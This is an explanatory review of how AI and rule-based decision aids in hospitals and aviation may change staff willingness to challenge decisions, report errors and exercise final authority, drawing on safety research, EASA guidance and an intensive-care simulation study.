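# How AI decision aids affect speaking up, incident reporting and human authority in safety-critical work

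## The three norms and how to tell whether they change

Hospitals, airlines and air traffic control centres depend on their staff to catch mistakes before anyone is hurt. Much of this depends on three norms. Staff challenge decisions that look wrong to them, even when those decisions come from someone senior. They report errors and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. And they know who has the final say. Organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents, which theorists call high-reliability organisations, rely on all three norms.

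Many of these workplaces now use decision aids, which give a nurse, pilot or controller an alert, score, recommendation or instruction. Some use machine learning, and many older ones follow fixed rules. A doctor who doubts an alert has to decide whether to say so. A controller who went against an aid and turned out to be wrong has to decide whether to report it. A ward team that sees the aid and the senior doctor disagree has to know whose view prevails. The question is whether the aids strengthen or weaken the three norms.

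A single case shows how much the norms matter. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes a heart surgery patient for whom a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, had been hung in place of heparin, which prevents clots. An evening nurse found the error more than 24 hours after the patient's admission. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient in the meantime. Edmondson argued that failing to notice an error matters as much as making it.

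After someone notices a problem and speaks up, someone else still has to listen. *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) coded the conversation in 172 cockpit voice recordings of accidents between 1962 and 2018. In all but two, somebody had voiced a safety concern. Responses ranged from taking up the concern to ignoring or dismissing it. Every flight in the sample ended in an accident, so the recordings can't show how often voicing a concern prevents one. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis covering 412 incidents, found that listening to concerns restored a team's understanding of its situation, which made the incidents less severe.

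### What the terms mean

*Reporting culture* is the shared habit of telling the organisation about errors, near misses and hazards. In the radiotherapy department that Jung and colleagues (2023) studied in *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, a typical near miss was a wrongly planned radiation dose that a physicist caught before treatment. The patient is unharmed whether or not the physicist reports it, but without a report nobody asks how the wrong plan got that far.

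*Just culture* is the policy that makes such a report safe to file. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the aviation definition, under which the organisation does not punish people for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. For example, a controller who misreads a new display after a half-day course has made an honest mistake, but one who switches off a warning because the noise is annoying has not.

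*Speaking up* is the behaviour of voicing a doubt, objection or concern to someone who can act on it, as when a co-pilot tells the captain that the approach is too fast. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished or humiliated. In the most authoritarian unit that Edmondson studied, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Others on that unit probably concluded that it was risky to admit mistakes. The belief and the behaviour usually go together, though a brave or desperate person can speak up without any psychological safety.

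*Human authority* is a person's right and practical ability to make the final decision, including against the machine's advice. An *override* is a decision not to follow a decision aid's output, such as a pilot breaking off a landing that the automatic system would have continued. An anaesthetist who may override an infusion pump but must go through three menus to do so while the patient's blood pressure drops has the right but little practical ability.

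### How much the aid leaves to the person

Decision aids vary widely in how much they leave for people to decide. A risk score leaves nearly the whole decision to staff. An alert signals when to pay attention, and a recommendation suggests what to do. Some alerts trigger a protocol that staff must follow. The most automated systems act on their own unless a person stops them.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, set out a similar scale, from Level 1A to Level 3B, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. EASA assigns the human user a degree of authority at each level, and defines authority as the ability of either the person or the system to make decisions without the other's approval. The table shows the everyday types beside EASA's levels.

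| Type of aid | Example | Nearest EASA level | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number estimating how likely a ward patient is to deteriorate | 1A | Full |
| Alert | A warning that this patient's readings have crossed a threshold | 1A, or 1B if it presents options for action | Full |
| Recommendation | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends | 1B | Full |
| Alert that triggers a mandatory protocol | A warning after which hospital policy obliges the nurse to order tests | 1A or 1B | Full on paper |
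| Acts unless stopped, user can check every decision | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off | 2A | Full |
| Acts unless stopped, shares decisions with the user | A "virtual co-pilot" that divides tasks with a single human pilot | 2B | Partial |
| Acts unless stopped, user steps in when alerted | An operator overseeing a fleet of drones who can end one drone's flight | 3A | Limited |
| Acts with no user involved | A fully unsupervised operation | 3B | Not applicable |

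The mandatory protocol fits EASA's scale badly. The system only raises an alert, so by EASA's test the nurse keeps full authority. In practice, the hospital has already made the decision through its policy, and the nurse can depart from it only by breaking a rule or finding someone entitled to waive it. EASA's scale covers how a designer divides decisions between person and machine, but not the rules an employer then adds.

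Two other features of the scale matter when reading studies and accident reports. EASA classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so an older rule-based alarm gets no level even if it leaves the pilot just as much to decide as a new one. EASA also bases a system's level on the most the system can do, so a virtual co-pilot classed as 2B stays 2B on a flight where it only offers advice.

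The guidance is also still changing. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that extends it to Level 3, where the human may be at a remote site or absent, and took comments until August 12. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) added that the human needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery, rather than just a place "in the loop".

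### Silence with and without doubt

According to the same September paper, operators may trust a system's output too much or too little. A well-known form of trusting it too much is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a pharmacist may approve a wrong dose because the software raised no warning.

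Automation bias and reluctance to speak up look the same from the outside, because in both cases the aid is wrong and nobody says anything. *Walking the Plank*, a paper on how to study speaking up in the laboratory, offers a way to distinguish them by recording separately whether a person is concerned and whether the person says so. A pharmacist who never doubted the software needs better ways of checking it, while one who doubted it but expected the boss to react badly to criticism of the new system needs a boss who shows that objections are welcome. Counting only how many people followed a wrong recommendation doesn't distinguish these two cases.

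Objections also differ in their target. A nurse can reject the machine's output, often with a single click that no colleague sees. This override exercises the nurse's authority, but it isn't speaking up, because nobody who could act on the doubt has heard it.

The same aid could make some objections to a colleague easier and others harder, even on one ward in the same week. Suppose a junior nurse thinks a patient is getting worse and the doctor disagrees. If the aid's risk score is high, the nurse can point to it rather than rely on a hunch. If the score is low, the nurse has to contradict both the doctor and the score. High override rates would not show that staff are willing to challenge colleagues, because staff who readily dismiss a machine's alerts may still never contradict a surgeon.

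Researchers can observe this sort of challenge directly. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes a method for coding how people respond when a colleague raises a concern in natural conversation. According to the LSE, where the method was developed, it can compare responses before and after an intervention. Researchers could use it to study the introduction of a decision aid.

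### Why a count of reports misleads

Incident report counts are an imperfect measure of the reporting norm, for a reason that goes back to Edmondson's 1996 study. They do seem much easier to obtain, since hospitals and airlines already collect the reports and could compare the counts from before and after the aid arrives.

Edmondson found higher rates of detected drug errors in hospital units that staff rated well, although she had expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential written reports from staff. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units in a separate survey. The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Its correlation with how well the nurse manager coached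 the staff was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and its correlations with the quality of relationships and the unit's perceived performance were about the same.

Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to tell anyone, and that people in the better-run units were more willing. Several details favour this explanation over the possibility that good managers make people careless. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them. It was 0.31 for errors that the chart reviews also picked up, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Harm that involved no human error showed no link with the unit's management. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed and interviewed people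 in each of the eight units and ranked the units by openness. The ranking was close to the order of the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

Eight units is a very small sample, and a direct survey score for willingness to report correlated with detected errors at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also said that the data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so it was unknown whether the open units made fewer mistakes.

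A high report count can also come from staff who don't feel safe speaking up. In the radiotherapy department that Jung and colleagues studied, senior doctors had the highest psychological safety, averaging 5.68 out of 7, and filed the fewest reports. The radiation therapists averaged 3.56 and filed 1.35 reports each over a year; the physicists and dose planners, who also scored low, filed 1.78 each. Interviews with 24 staff suggested that doctors with a complaint talked to someone directly, while staff who did not feel safe doing that filed a report, which a committee had to look at. The study covered only one department, and the researchers had to leave out the 36 percent of reports that were anonymous. Therapists and physicists may also see more errors because they work so closely with the doses. Still, a rising count can mean more errors, more openness or less openness.

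In a before-and-after comparison, the number of reports in each period equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. For example, a ward might make 10 medication errors a month, of which staff report 8. After the hospital introduces an aid that checks prescriptions, errors might fall to 6, of which staff report 3.

The ward is safer because it makes 40 percent fewer errors, but its reporting culture is worse. Staff now report 50 percent of errors, down from 80 percent, and the number of unreported errors has risen from 2 to 3 a month. The manager sees only that reports have fallen from 8 to 3. Reports would have fallen by the same amount if staff still reported 80 percent of errors and errors had dropped to just under 4 a month, or if the aid had prevented no errors and staff had cut their reporting to 30 percent.

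Choosing between these explanations requires an independent count of the errors. In *Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit*, Capuzzo, Nawfal and colleagues (2005) placed an observer in each of two four-bed units for two weeks of morning shifts, without telling the staff, and compared the observers' records with what staff reported. This method is slow and expensive, which is presumably why most evaluations use only the number of reports.

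Reports can miss much of the harm that occurs. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, checked whether hospitals' own systems contained harm events that it had already identified among patients. Of 266 events, 49 percent were missing, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 2012 the share missing was 86 percent, according to an HHS OIG memo.

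For 46 percent of the missed events, staff said they had not considered what happened to be harm, and for 18 percent they said recording it was not standard practice. Fear was not the main reason they gave. The same problem affects the reporting of decision aids' errors. A nurse who dismisses a wrong recommendation just in time has had a near miss by the ordinary definition, but it will go unreported if everyone on the ward thinks of it as just another computer error.

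Workload also makes the number of reports harder to interpret. Kaya and colleagues found in English health service data that work pressure, harassment and a compassionate culture all helped to predict reporting, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting* (2023). An aid that raises or lowers staff workload might therefore change the number of reports without changing how safe staff feel filing them.

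### How little research measures reporting at all

Solid evidence on what changes reporting and speaking up when no AI is involved would help, but one large part of the field has hardly any. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed quantitative studies, published from January 2021 to July 2026, of how hospitals and other health care employers treat staff after something goes wrong. Its primary outcome was reporting and disclosure. Of the 6,838 records it screened, it kept 44 studies. Forty measured staff distress or recovery, 21 measured consequences for their working lives, such as wanting to quit, and one measured disclosure to patients. None followed staff over time with change in reporting or speaking up as a main outcome.

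The review covers only staff affected by an incident, so it excludes work like Edmondson's. But the studies it includes are about just culture, support from managers and openness, the conditions that are supposed to make people report, and they almost always measured how staff felt.

In one of the few studies in the review with a safety result, recorded adverse events fell by 34 percent, from 50 before a support programme for intensive care nurses began to 33 afterwards. The programme also changed the procedures for reporting adverse events, so the lower count may reflect a change in reporting rather than in how many events occurred.

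## What organisational theory and aviation experts predict

Few studies measure reporting or speaking up directly, so predictions about how decision aids will affect these norms rest mostly on theory. Much of that theory is older than modern machine learning and is based on nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and cockpits. Theorists disagreed about whether good habits, such as speaking up and reporting, can keep a complicated operation safe. Their disagreement affects how much it matters if an aid weakens those habits.

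### The habits of high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in reply, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied high-reliability organisations. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five principles these organisations share. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich applied the principles to AI and argued that in high-risk work, people and software must meet them together.

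*Preoccupation with failure* is the principle closest to the reporting norm. People in these organisations assume their systems can fail in ways they haven't yet seen. They study near misses and encourage reports of every mistake and anomaly. According to Dietterich, they even take a period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

A decision aid could help detect incidents. Dietterich proposed that AI systems monitor themselves, the human team and the environment for near misses and anomalies. Software can check every radar track from a shift, while people report only what they notice and think is worth the trouble. In the hospitals that the HHS inspector general checked, staff often didn't record harm because they hadn't thought of it as harm. Software can log every pair of aircraft that came too close without relying on anyone's opinion of the event, though somebody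 still has to decide what counts as too close.

But a reliable aid also produces long periods without visible failures, and staff may conclude that there is nothing left to look for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they ignored or discounted incidents. An operator who is sure that a machine can't give an overdose will attribute a patient's burns to something else and see no incident to report.

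Automatic logging could also weaken the habit of reporting. A controller who knows that the software has recorded an event may see no point in filing a report about it. But the log holds only what the sensors picked up, such as the distance between two aircraft. It doesn't show that the controller misunderstood a new procedure, or that a colleague nearly made the same mistake last week. Without those reports, the organisation could understand less about why events happen, even if it records more of them.

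Existing reporting forms may also fail to record the aid's part in an event. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots who report their mistakes immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, expects the system to need new categories for AI. Without them, a pilot who followed bad advice from an AI assistant might report the event as an ordinary navigation error.

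*Reluctance to simplify* means considering several explanations of an event, which these organisations do by hiring people with varied backgrounds and holding frequent adversarial reviews. An aid can add an explanation nobody had considered, but it can also end the discussion by reducing a complicated case to a number. Kroll and colleagues cite software that chose which US patients would get extra care and used past health spending to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

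How an organisation presents its safety data can affect whether people find patterns in it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes an airport where developers hoped that machine learning would find patterns in the safety records, but there were too few incidents. When the developers showed the data to operational staff at a meeting, a pattern soon emerged. The airport's staff now explore the data through interactive displays.

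*Sensitivity to operations* means that some people always know in detail what is happening. One prototype cockpit assistant supports this by highlighting the instrument that a startled pilot should look at. But people may watch the aid instead of the aircraft or the patient, so Kirwan (2025) recommends also giving pilots an overview of the system's safety that no AI has filtered.

*Commitment to resilience* means practising for surprises, including quickly forming teams to improvise a solution. Another prototype takes less than a minute to list up to three airports for a diverted flight, a search that takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The crew can use the time saved to question the options. But a crew that always gets a list loses practice at making one, and the software has the least training data for rare emergencies.

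### Who counts as the expert

The last of the five principles, *deference to expertise*, is the most relevant to challenge and authority. In a high-reliability organisation, the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Dietterich uses an older name for this principle, "under-specification of structures", meaning that problems do not all have to pass through a fixed chain.

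An aid can help the right person prevail, as when a high risk score backs up a junior nurse who has watched the patient all night. Dietterich also suggested that AI systems track what they and the people they work with are good at, so that they can send a problem to someone able to solve it.

Problems arise if staff treat the aid itself as the expert. A risk score that is very accurate across ten thousand patients may still not account for the fact that the patient being treated has turned grey and started sweating. A doctor who follows the score anyway is deferring to the people who chose its data and threshold, and they have never seen the patient. Kirwan (2025) warns that the more people think of an assistant as a person, the more likely they are to surrender authority to it and doubt themselves.

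Rules about who may override an aid can also make rank matter again. If only a senior doctor may waive the aid's protocol, a nurse who first notices that it doesn't fit the patient needs permission to act. The aid would then strengthen the hierarchy, even if its advice were usually good.

Dietterich goes further, proposing that AI systems watch the team for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, with the power to halt operations when they detect them. Anyone in a high-reliability organisation can already stop the job, but colleagues probably couldn't argue with software that did so, as they can with a person. A team that knows software is monitoring it for hubris may also speak less freely, and *preoccupation with failure* depends on people speaking freely. Dietterich doesn't consider that risk in the short note.

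Dietterich argued that organisations shouldn't use AI where the people around it have no chance of achieving high reliability. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were false. Dietterich thought that the force could cope by having people check every alarm, but that an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do this when facing someone who might be armed. Even with the right to challenge the software, the officer would have no time to do so.

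### Why good habits may not be enough

Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives less reason for optimism about decision aids. He argued that a system is prone to such accidents when its parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in. A decision aid can add to both problems. For example, if a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all begin to rely on the same software to check a drug dose, the hospital still has three checks on paper, but one software error can get past them all. Similarly, Kirwan (2025) argues that AI could make the barriers against an aviation accident less independent of each other.

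On this view, reporting near misses helps to prevent repeats but does little to prevent the next accident, which will come from a new combination of faults. Perrow also saw a contradiction over authority. Unforeseen interactions require people on the spot to be free to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires fast responses set in advance. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. An alert that triggers a mandatory protocol favours the prescribed response, so it should work well except for patients whose conditions the protocol wasn't designed to cover.

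Kroll and colleagues accept much of this. The AUC in their title ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model performs. They argue that a high AUC doesn't make a system safe, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. But they reject the idea that disasters are freak events. In the cases they discuss, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew of the hazard beforehand and the organisation failed to act. They blame causes including constant rush and cultures of "no bad news". Their remedies include senior posts for safety staff and rewards for curmudgeons, people who find fault with everything.

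If they are right, speaking up and listening matter more than Perrow's theory implies. But their evidence comes only from disasters, just as the cockpit recordings come only from accidents, and engineers presumably also warn about many systems that never fail.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch a process that almost never goes wrong, which is exhausting, and take over when it does, using skills they have rarely practised. They may therefore need more training than their predecessors. Bainbridge's argument implies that operators can keep full formal authority while losing the practical ability to use it. It also implies that they will challenge the machine and report problems less often, because people who are out of practice don't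 notice when it is wrong.

A prototype for air traffic control towers shows how this might happen. It suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway and puts the change into effect if the controller doesn't respond within a short time, so silence counts as consent. According to Kirwan (2025), the controllers said they would probably use it when they were busy rather than all the time, partly because they feared losing their skills. That seems a sensible way to stay in practice, but controllers have the least attention to spare for a wrong suggestion when they are busy, and this design puts a suggestion into effect even if nobody has looked at it.

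When such a system fails, people tend to ask why the controller didn't step in. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who had little control over an automated system but gets the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. Kroll and colleagues similarly complain that much current work on AI safety passes responsibility for safety to front-line developers and to users.

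Elish's idea suggests that staff will become less candid about the aid's part in their decisions. A pilot who fears blame both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice has a reason not to mention any doubt in a report. But the same fear could lead to more reports, because a pharmacist who expects to be blamed for the software's next mistake may want its earlier ones on record.

### The decision to speak

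Whether a nurse tells a doctor "I don't think that's right" depends on what the nurse expects to happen next. Researchers who study employee voice, meaning how and when staff raise problems at work, explain the decision by two judgements: whether it is safe to speak, and whether speaking will change anything. A simple inequality combines them. A person speaks up when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that someone will heed the objection, *H* is the harm that heeding it would avert, and *C* is the personal downside of speaking up, such as embarrassment or an angry manager. All three are the speaker's own estimates, and *H* already allows for the chance that the objection is mistaken.

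In the earlier example, a junior nurse thinks a patient is getting worse. On an arbitrary scale, the harm to the patient is 10 and the harm to the nurse from contradicting the doctor is 3. The nurse thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the doctor will listen, so the expected benefit of speaking is 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is more than 3, so the nurse speaks.

Now the hospital adds a risk score, and the patient's score is low. The doctor can cite it against the nurse's concern, so the chance of being heeded drops to 20 percent. The nurse is also less sure of being right, which lowers the expected harm to 6. The product is 1.2, and the nurse says nothing. If the score had been high, the chance of being heeded might have risen to 80 percent and the expected harm to 12. What the nurse stood to lose by speaking up might have dropped to 1, because the nurse could attribute the concern to the score.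 The product would be 9.6, and almost anyone would speak up.

An aid can also change these terms without producing a score for the case at hand. Staff will think their objection prevents little harm if they expect the software to catch the problem anyway, but they may think it prevents a great deal if they know the same faulty software runs on forty wards. Objecting becomes harder when the system records who disagreed with it, and easier when the system routinely prompts staff for a second opinion. The chance of being heeded depends partly on whether anyone has the power to change the software. A ward manager can rewrite a rota but probably can't retrain a supplier's model.

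Because *p* multiplies *H*, a policy of not punishing people has limited effect on staff who think that nobody will listen. The policy makes reporting safer, but a report still takes ten minutes to write. If the last five reports about false alarms changed nothing, a nurse may reasonably decide not to write a sixth.

People don't do this arithmetic at the bedside, and some speak up out of duty whatever the odds. The downsides of speaking up and the harm from staying silent also fall on different people, so there is no natural unit for comparing them. The inequality still helps explain why an aid might silence someone who has a doubt. If automation bias has removed the doubt, *H* is zero and reducing the downsides of speaking up won't help.

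It also explains why people who don't speak up in person may still file a report, as staff in Jung's radiotherapy department did. Filing a report was presumably easier for them than confronting someone, and more likely to get attention.

### What three aviation experts expected

The most detailed forecast of how AI might affect these norms comes from aviation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL describes how three safety culture specialists used an existing staff questionnaire to consider the effects of introducing an "intelligent assistant" in cockpits, control towers and airports. Air traffic organisations in more than 30 European countries have used the questionnaire over two decades. It has 48 items grouped into eight dimensions, and staff normally fill it in anonymously about their own workplace.

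Nobody could do that here, because the assistants didn't exist. Kirwan was interested in systems at EASA's Level 2B and above, which can start tasks and negotiate with a pilot. So the most experienced of the three, who had worked on more than 30 safety culture surveys, judged how an assistant might affect the answer to each of the 48 items. The other two independently reviewed the results and raised queries and alternatives, then all three met to settle the assessment. They deliberately looked for benefits as well as harms.

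They expected a high impact on colleagues' commitment to safety, on just culture and reporting, and on the handling of risk. They expected a medium impact on staff and equipment, on procedures and training, on communication and learning, and on collaboration. They expected a low impact only on management's commitment to safety. The January 2024 preprint of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* lists 22 of the 48 individual items as high, 18 as medium and 8 as low. Eight of the ten items on just culture and reporting are high.

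"High" refers to the size of the effect, not its direction. One of the high items is "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged." The experts thought that an assistant could raise a concern the crew had missed, but that the crew might come to see the assistant as a "snitch" for management.

Some ratings seem inconsistent with the comments beside them. For example, the item on whether staff would take a safety concern to their manager is rated low, but according to the comment, giving managers full access to the assistant's records would probably be a "deal-breaker" for honest teamwork. If so, the effect on whether staff confide in managers should be large.

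The preprint lists 18 concerns and 18 benefits, and Kirwan concluded that the two were broadly equal. This comparison counts ideas without weighing how likely or serious each one is, and similar totals are unsurprising because the experts had set out to find both kinds. Kirwan noted that losing a strong safety culture could have much more dramatic consequences than the benefits would.

The central worry is that AI could weaken *safety citizenship*, a person's desire to keep themselves and others safe beyond what their job description requires. Kirwan takes the idea from earlier work on industrial automation. It rests on a theory of motivation that says people need to feel that they act by choice, are good at what they do and belong. Controllers who separate aircraft themselves have all three feelings, but those who watch software do it may start to think of safety as the software's job and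 see less reason to speak up about a hazard. AI could also make roles unclear and make people fear losing their jobs, both of which can weaken safety citizenship.

In early trials, small groups of pilots and controllers tried the startle assistant and a tower assistant. Kirwan saw no indication that either would damage safety culture, since people stayed in charge and could switch the cockpit system off. Kirwan places the critical point at Level 2B, where the system begins to act on its own initiative. Below that level, an aid might even give people more control over safety. The forecast therefore applies less to the risk scores and alerts now common in hospitals, which leave much more to staff.

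### Making an assistant useful without making it an informer

Several of the benefits the experts listed depend on the assistant speaking up itself. It could voice a concern when a crew is about to do something unsafe. Airlines already train crews to question each other through crew resource management, a practice that grew out of crashes in the late 1970s, and the experts suggested including the assistant in that training. They thought it should phrase its concern as a question, which would sound less like policing. If it asked too many questions, crews might come to see it as a troublemaker.

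Kirwan's paper leaves open how an AI assistant that questions the captain would affect the human crew's willingness to speak up. A co-pilot who often hears the assistant do this may come to see such questions as normal, or may leave the questioning to the assistant, even when it misses something.

An assistant could also draft incident reports. It would record the sequence of events and the signals that came before, and a person would add the narrative. This would make reporting faster, and the experts thought it could greatly increase the number of reports, depending on where the system's threshold was set. That number would then be an even worse measure of reporting culture than it is now, because an engineer could double it by changing the threshold.

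The boldest proposal is a "living black box" that records what happened, what the assistant advised and how the crew decided. After an accident, the record could show that a pilot had no realistic chance to step in, which would help people caught in Elish's moral crumple zone. But the experts also expected people to talk differently around the assistant if anyone ever used the recordings in a disciplinary or criminal case. A captain who thinks aloud about a doubt, as training teaches, would be creating evidence for such a case.

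Kirwan therefore proposed that middle managers make sure assistants aren't used to police staff, and that companies agree a just culture policy with the unions. The preprint adds that the recordings should be used only for safety learning. These rules are sensible, but an airline that promises not to punish a pilot can't promise that a prosecutor won't. The experts accepted that courts and passengers might take a harsher view.

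If an assistant collects very good data on daily work, developers may plan changes from that data and stop asking the people who do the work. The experts also wondered whether managers would trust the assistant more than their own staff. Either would make frontline objections less likely to have any effect, even in a company that doesn't punish people for objecting.

### The missing follow-up

Kirwan called the analysis speculative and acknowledged that three experts is a small sample. The two reviewers worked from the first expert's assessment, which may have biased them towards it, and the paper gives no measure of how far they agreed. The questionnaire was validated for measuring staff's current attitudes, not for predicting attitudes to a machine that nobody has used.

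A better test was supposed to follow within 12 to 18 months. HAIKU, the EU project that funded the work, was building six prototype assistants. About 50 pilots and controllers were to use them in simulations and then fill in the same questionnaire. Those who were willing would also take part in interviews or focus groups.

The project ended on August 31, 2025, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, its entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's database of transport research. Kirwan (2025) reports two of the simulations, in which the startle assistant helped airline pilots quickly regain awareness and control after a lightning strike, but does not report any responses to the safety culture questionnaire.

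The project's official records contain no survey results. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which runs to February 2024, mentions the expert assessment and some initial safeguards. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, which lists the project's publications, includes a guidance report on safety culture, but the report's short description contains no findings. If the survey went ahead, its results may be in that report.

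Even if the results are good, a pilot's attitude after a few simulated flights may differ a great deal from their attitude after two years with an AI assistant, when skills have faded or a colleague has faced an inquiry. Kirwan (2025) suggests simulations that last for months, which would better show how people and AI adapt to each other.

### Predictions that evidence could test

Several of these views imply that people will challenge the machine less, but for different reasons. If Bainbridge is right, operators stay silent because they no longer notice the error, whereas Elish's view implies that some notice it but say nothing. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by recording whether operators had doubts separately from whether they voiced them. The table lists the predictions that follow from each view.

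| View | Challenge | Reporting | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reliability theory | Grows if anyone may question the aid | Grows if staff treat the aid's errors as near misses | Goes to whoever knows the case best, unless staff treat the aid as the expert |
| Normal accident theory | Often comes too late | Prevents repeats but not new combinations of faults | Fixed responses crowd out judgement on the spot |
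| Ironies of automation | Shrinks because people notice fewer errors | Shrinks for the same reason | Survives on paper and fades in practice |
| Moral crumple zone | Shrinks where a wrong override brings blame | Less candid, or more frequent in self-defence | People keep the responsibility without the control |
| Employee voice | Grows when the output supports the doubter and shrinks when it doesn't | Depends on whether earlier reports changed anything | Overrides grow rarer as their personal cost rises |
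| Kirwan's experts | Could grow or shrink, depending on whether crews see a helper or an informer | Counts rise with automatic drafting, while candour may fall | Most at risk from Level 2B upwards |

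## Simulation experiments on challenging the machine and colleagues

Simulation is the most direct way to test whether people challenge a machine, because researchers decide beforehand when the decision aid will be wrong. On a real ward, nobody may ever learn which recommendations were bad. Some simulation experiments also record whether people challenge each other.

### Doctors facing an unsafe dose

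In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors through a mock ward round in London. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw an AI tool's recommendation. The doctor could revise the doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

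The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received six, two of which were unsafe, with doses that were far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised. The first recommendation was always safe, so that every doctor began with some trust in the tool. There were 228 trials in total, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

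Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. No senior was there to give one, so this figure rests on the assumption that a senior would have rejected the dose. The 29 percent leaves out these requests, so comparing it with the 92 percent overstates how well the doctors told safe recommendations from unsafe ones.

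Junior doctors (those with under five years in intensive care) asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. Juniors stopped 79 percent of the unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These two figures can't average to the 83 percent reported for all doctors, so one of the three is probably an error. If referrals also count as stops, the figures rise to 94 percent for juniors and 91 percent for seniors.

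The unsafe advice also made doctors more likely to want a second opinion. They wanted one in 40 percent of cases before seeing the tool's recommendation and in 57 percent after seeing an unsafe one. Asking a senior for help is a form of speaking up, but these doctors only had to say that they wanted help, whereas on a night shift they might have to wake someone to get it.

Each doctor faced two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the machine. For most doctors, this meant hearing a colleague argue for the unsafe dose. Two of the 38, both junior, gave in, which is the 5 percent the paper reports.

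The doctors' firmness is reassuring because the nurse was usually wrong, but it would be dangerous if the nurse were right. The doctors accepted about one in six unsafe recommendations, so a few had probably already accepted the unsafe dose when the nurse spoke. The only two doctors who changed their minds both moved towards the unsafe dose. These numbers are far too small to show that doctors ignore nurses who object to a machine, but a larger experiment could test this by having the nurse argue against bad advice that the doctor has accepted.

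A doctor could stop the machine from giving its recommended dose and still move their own prescription closer to it. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of all trials after seeing the recommendation. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were so extreme. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help.

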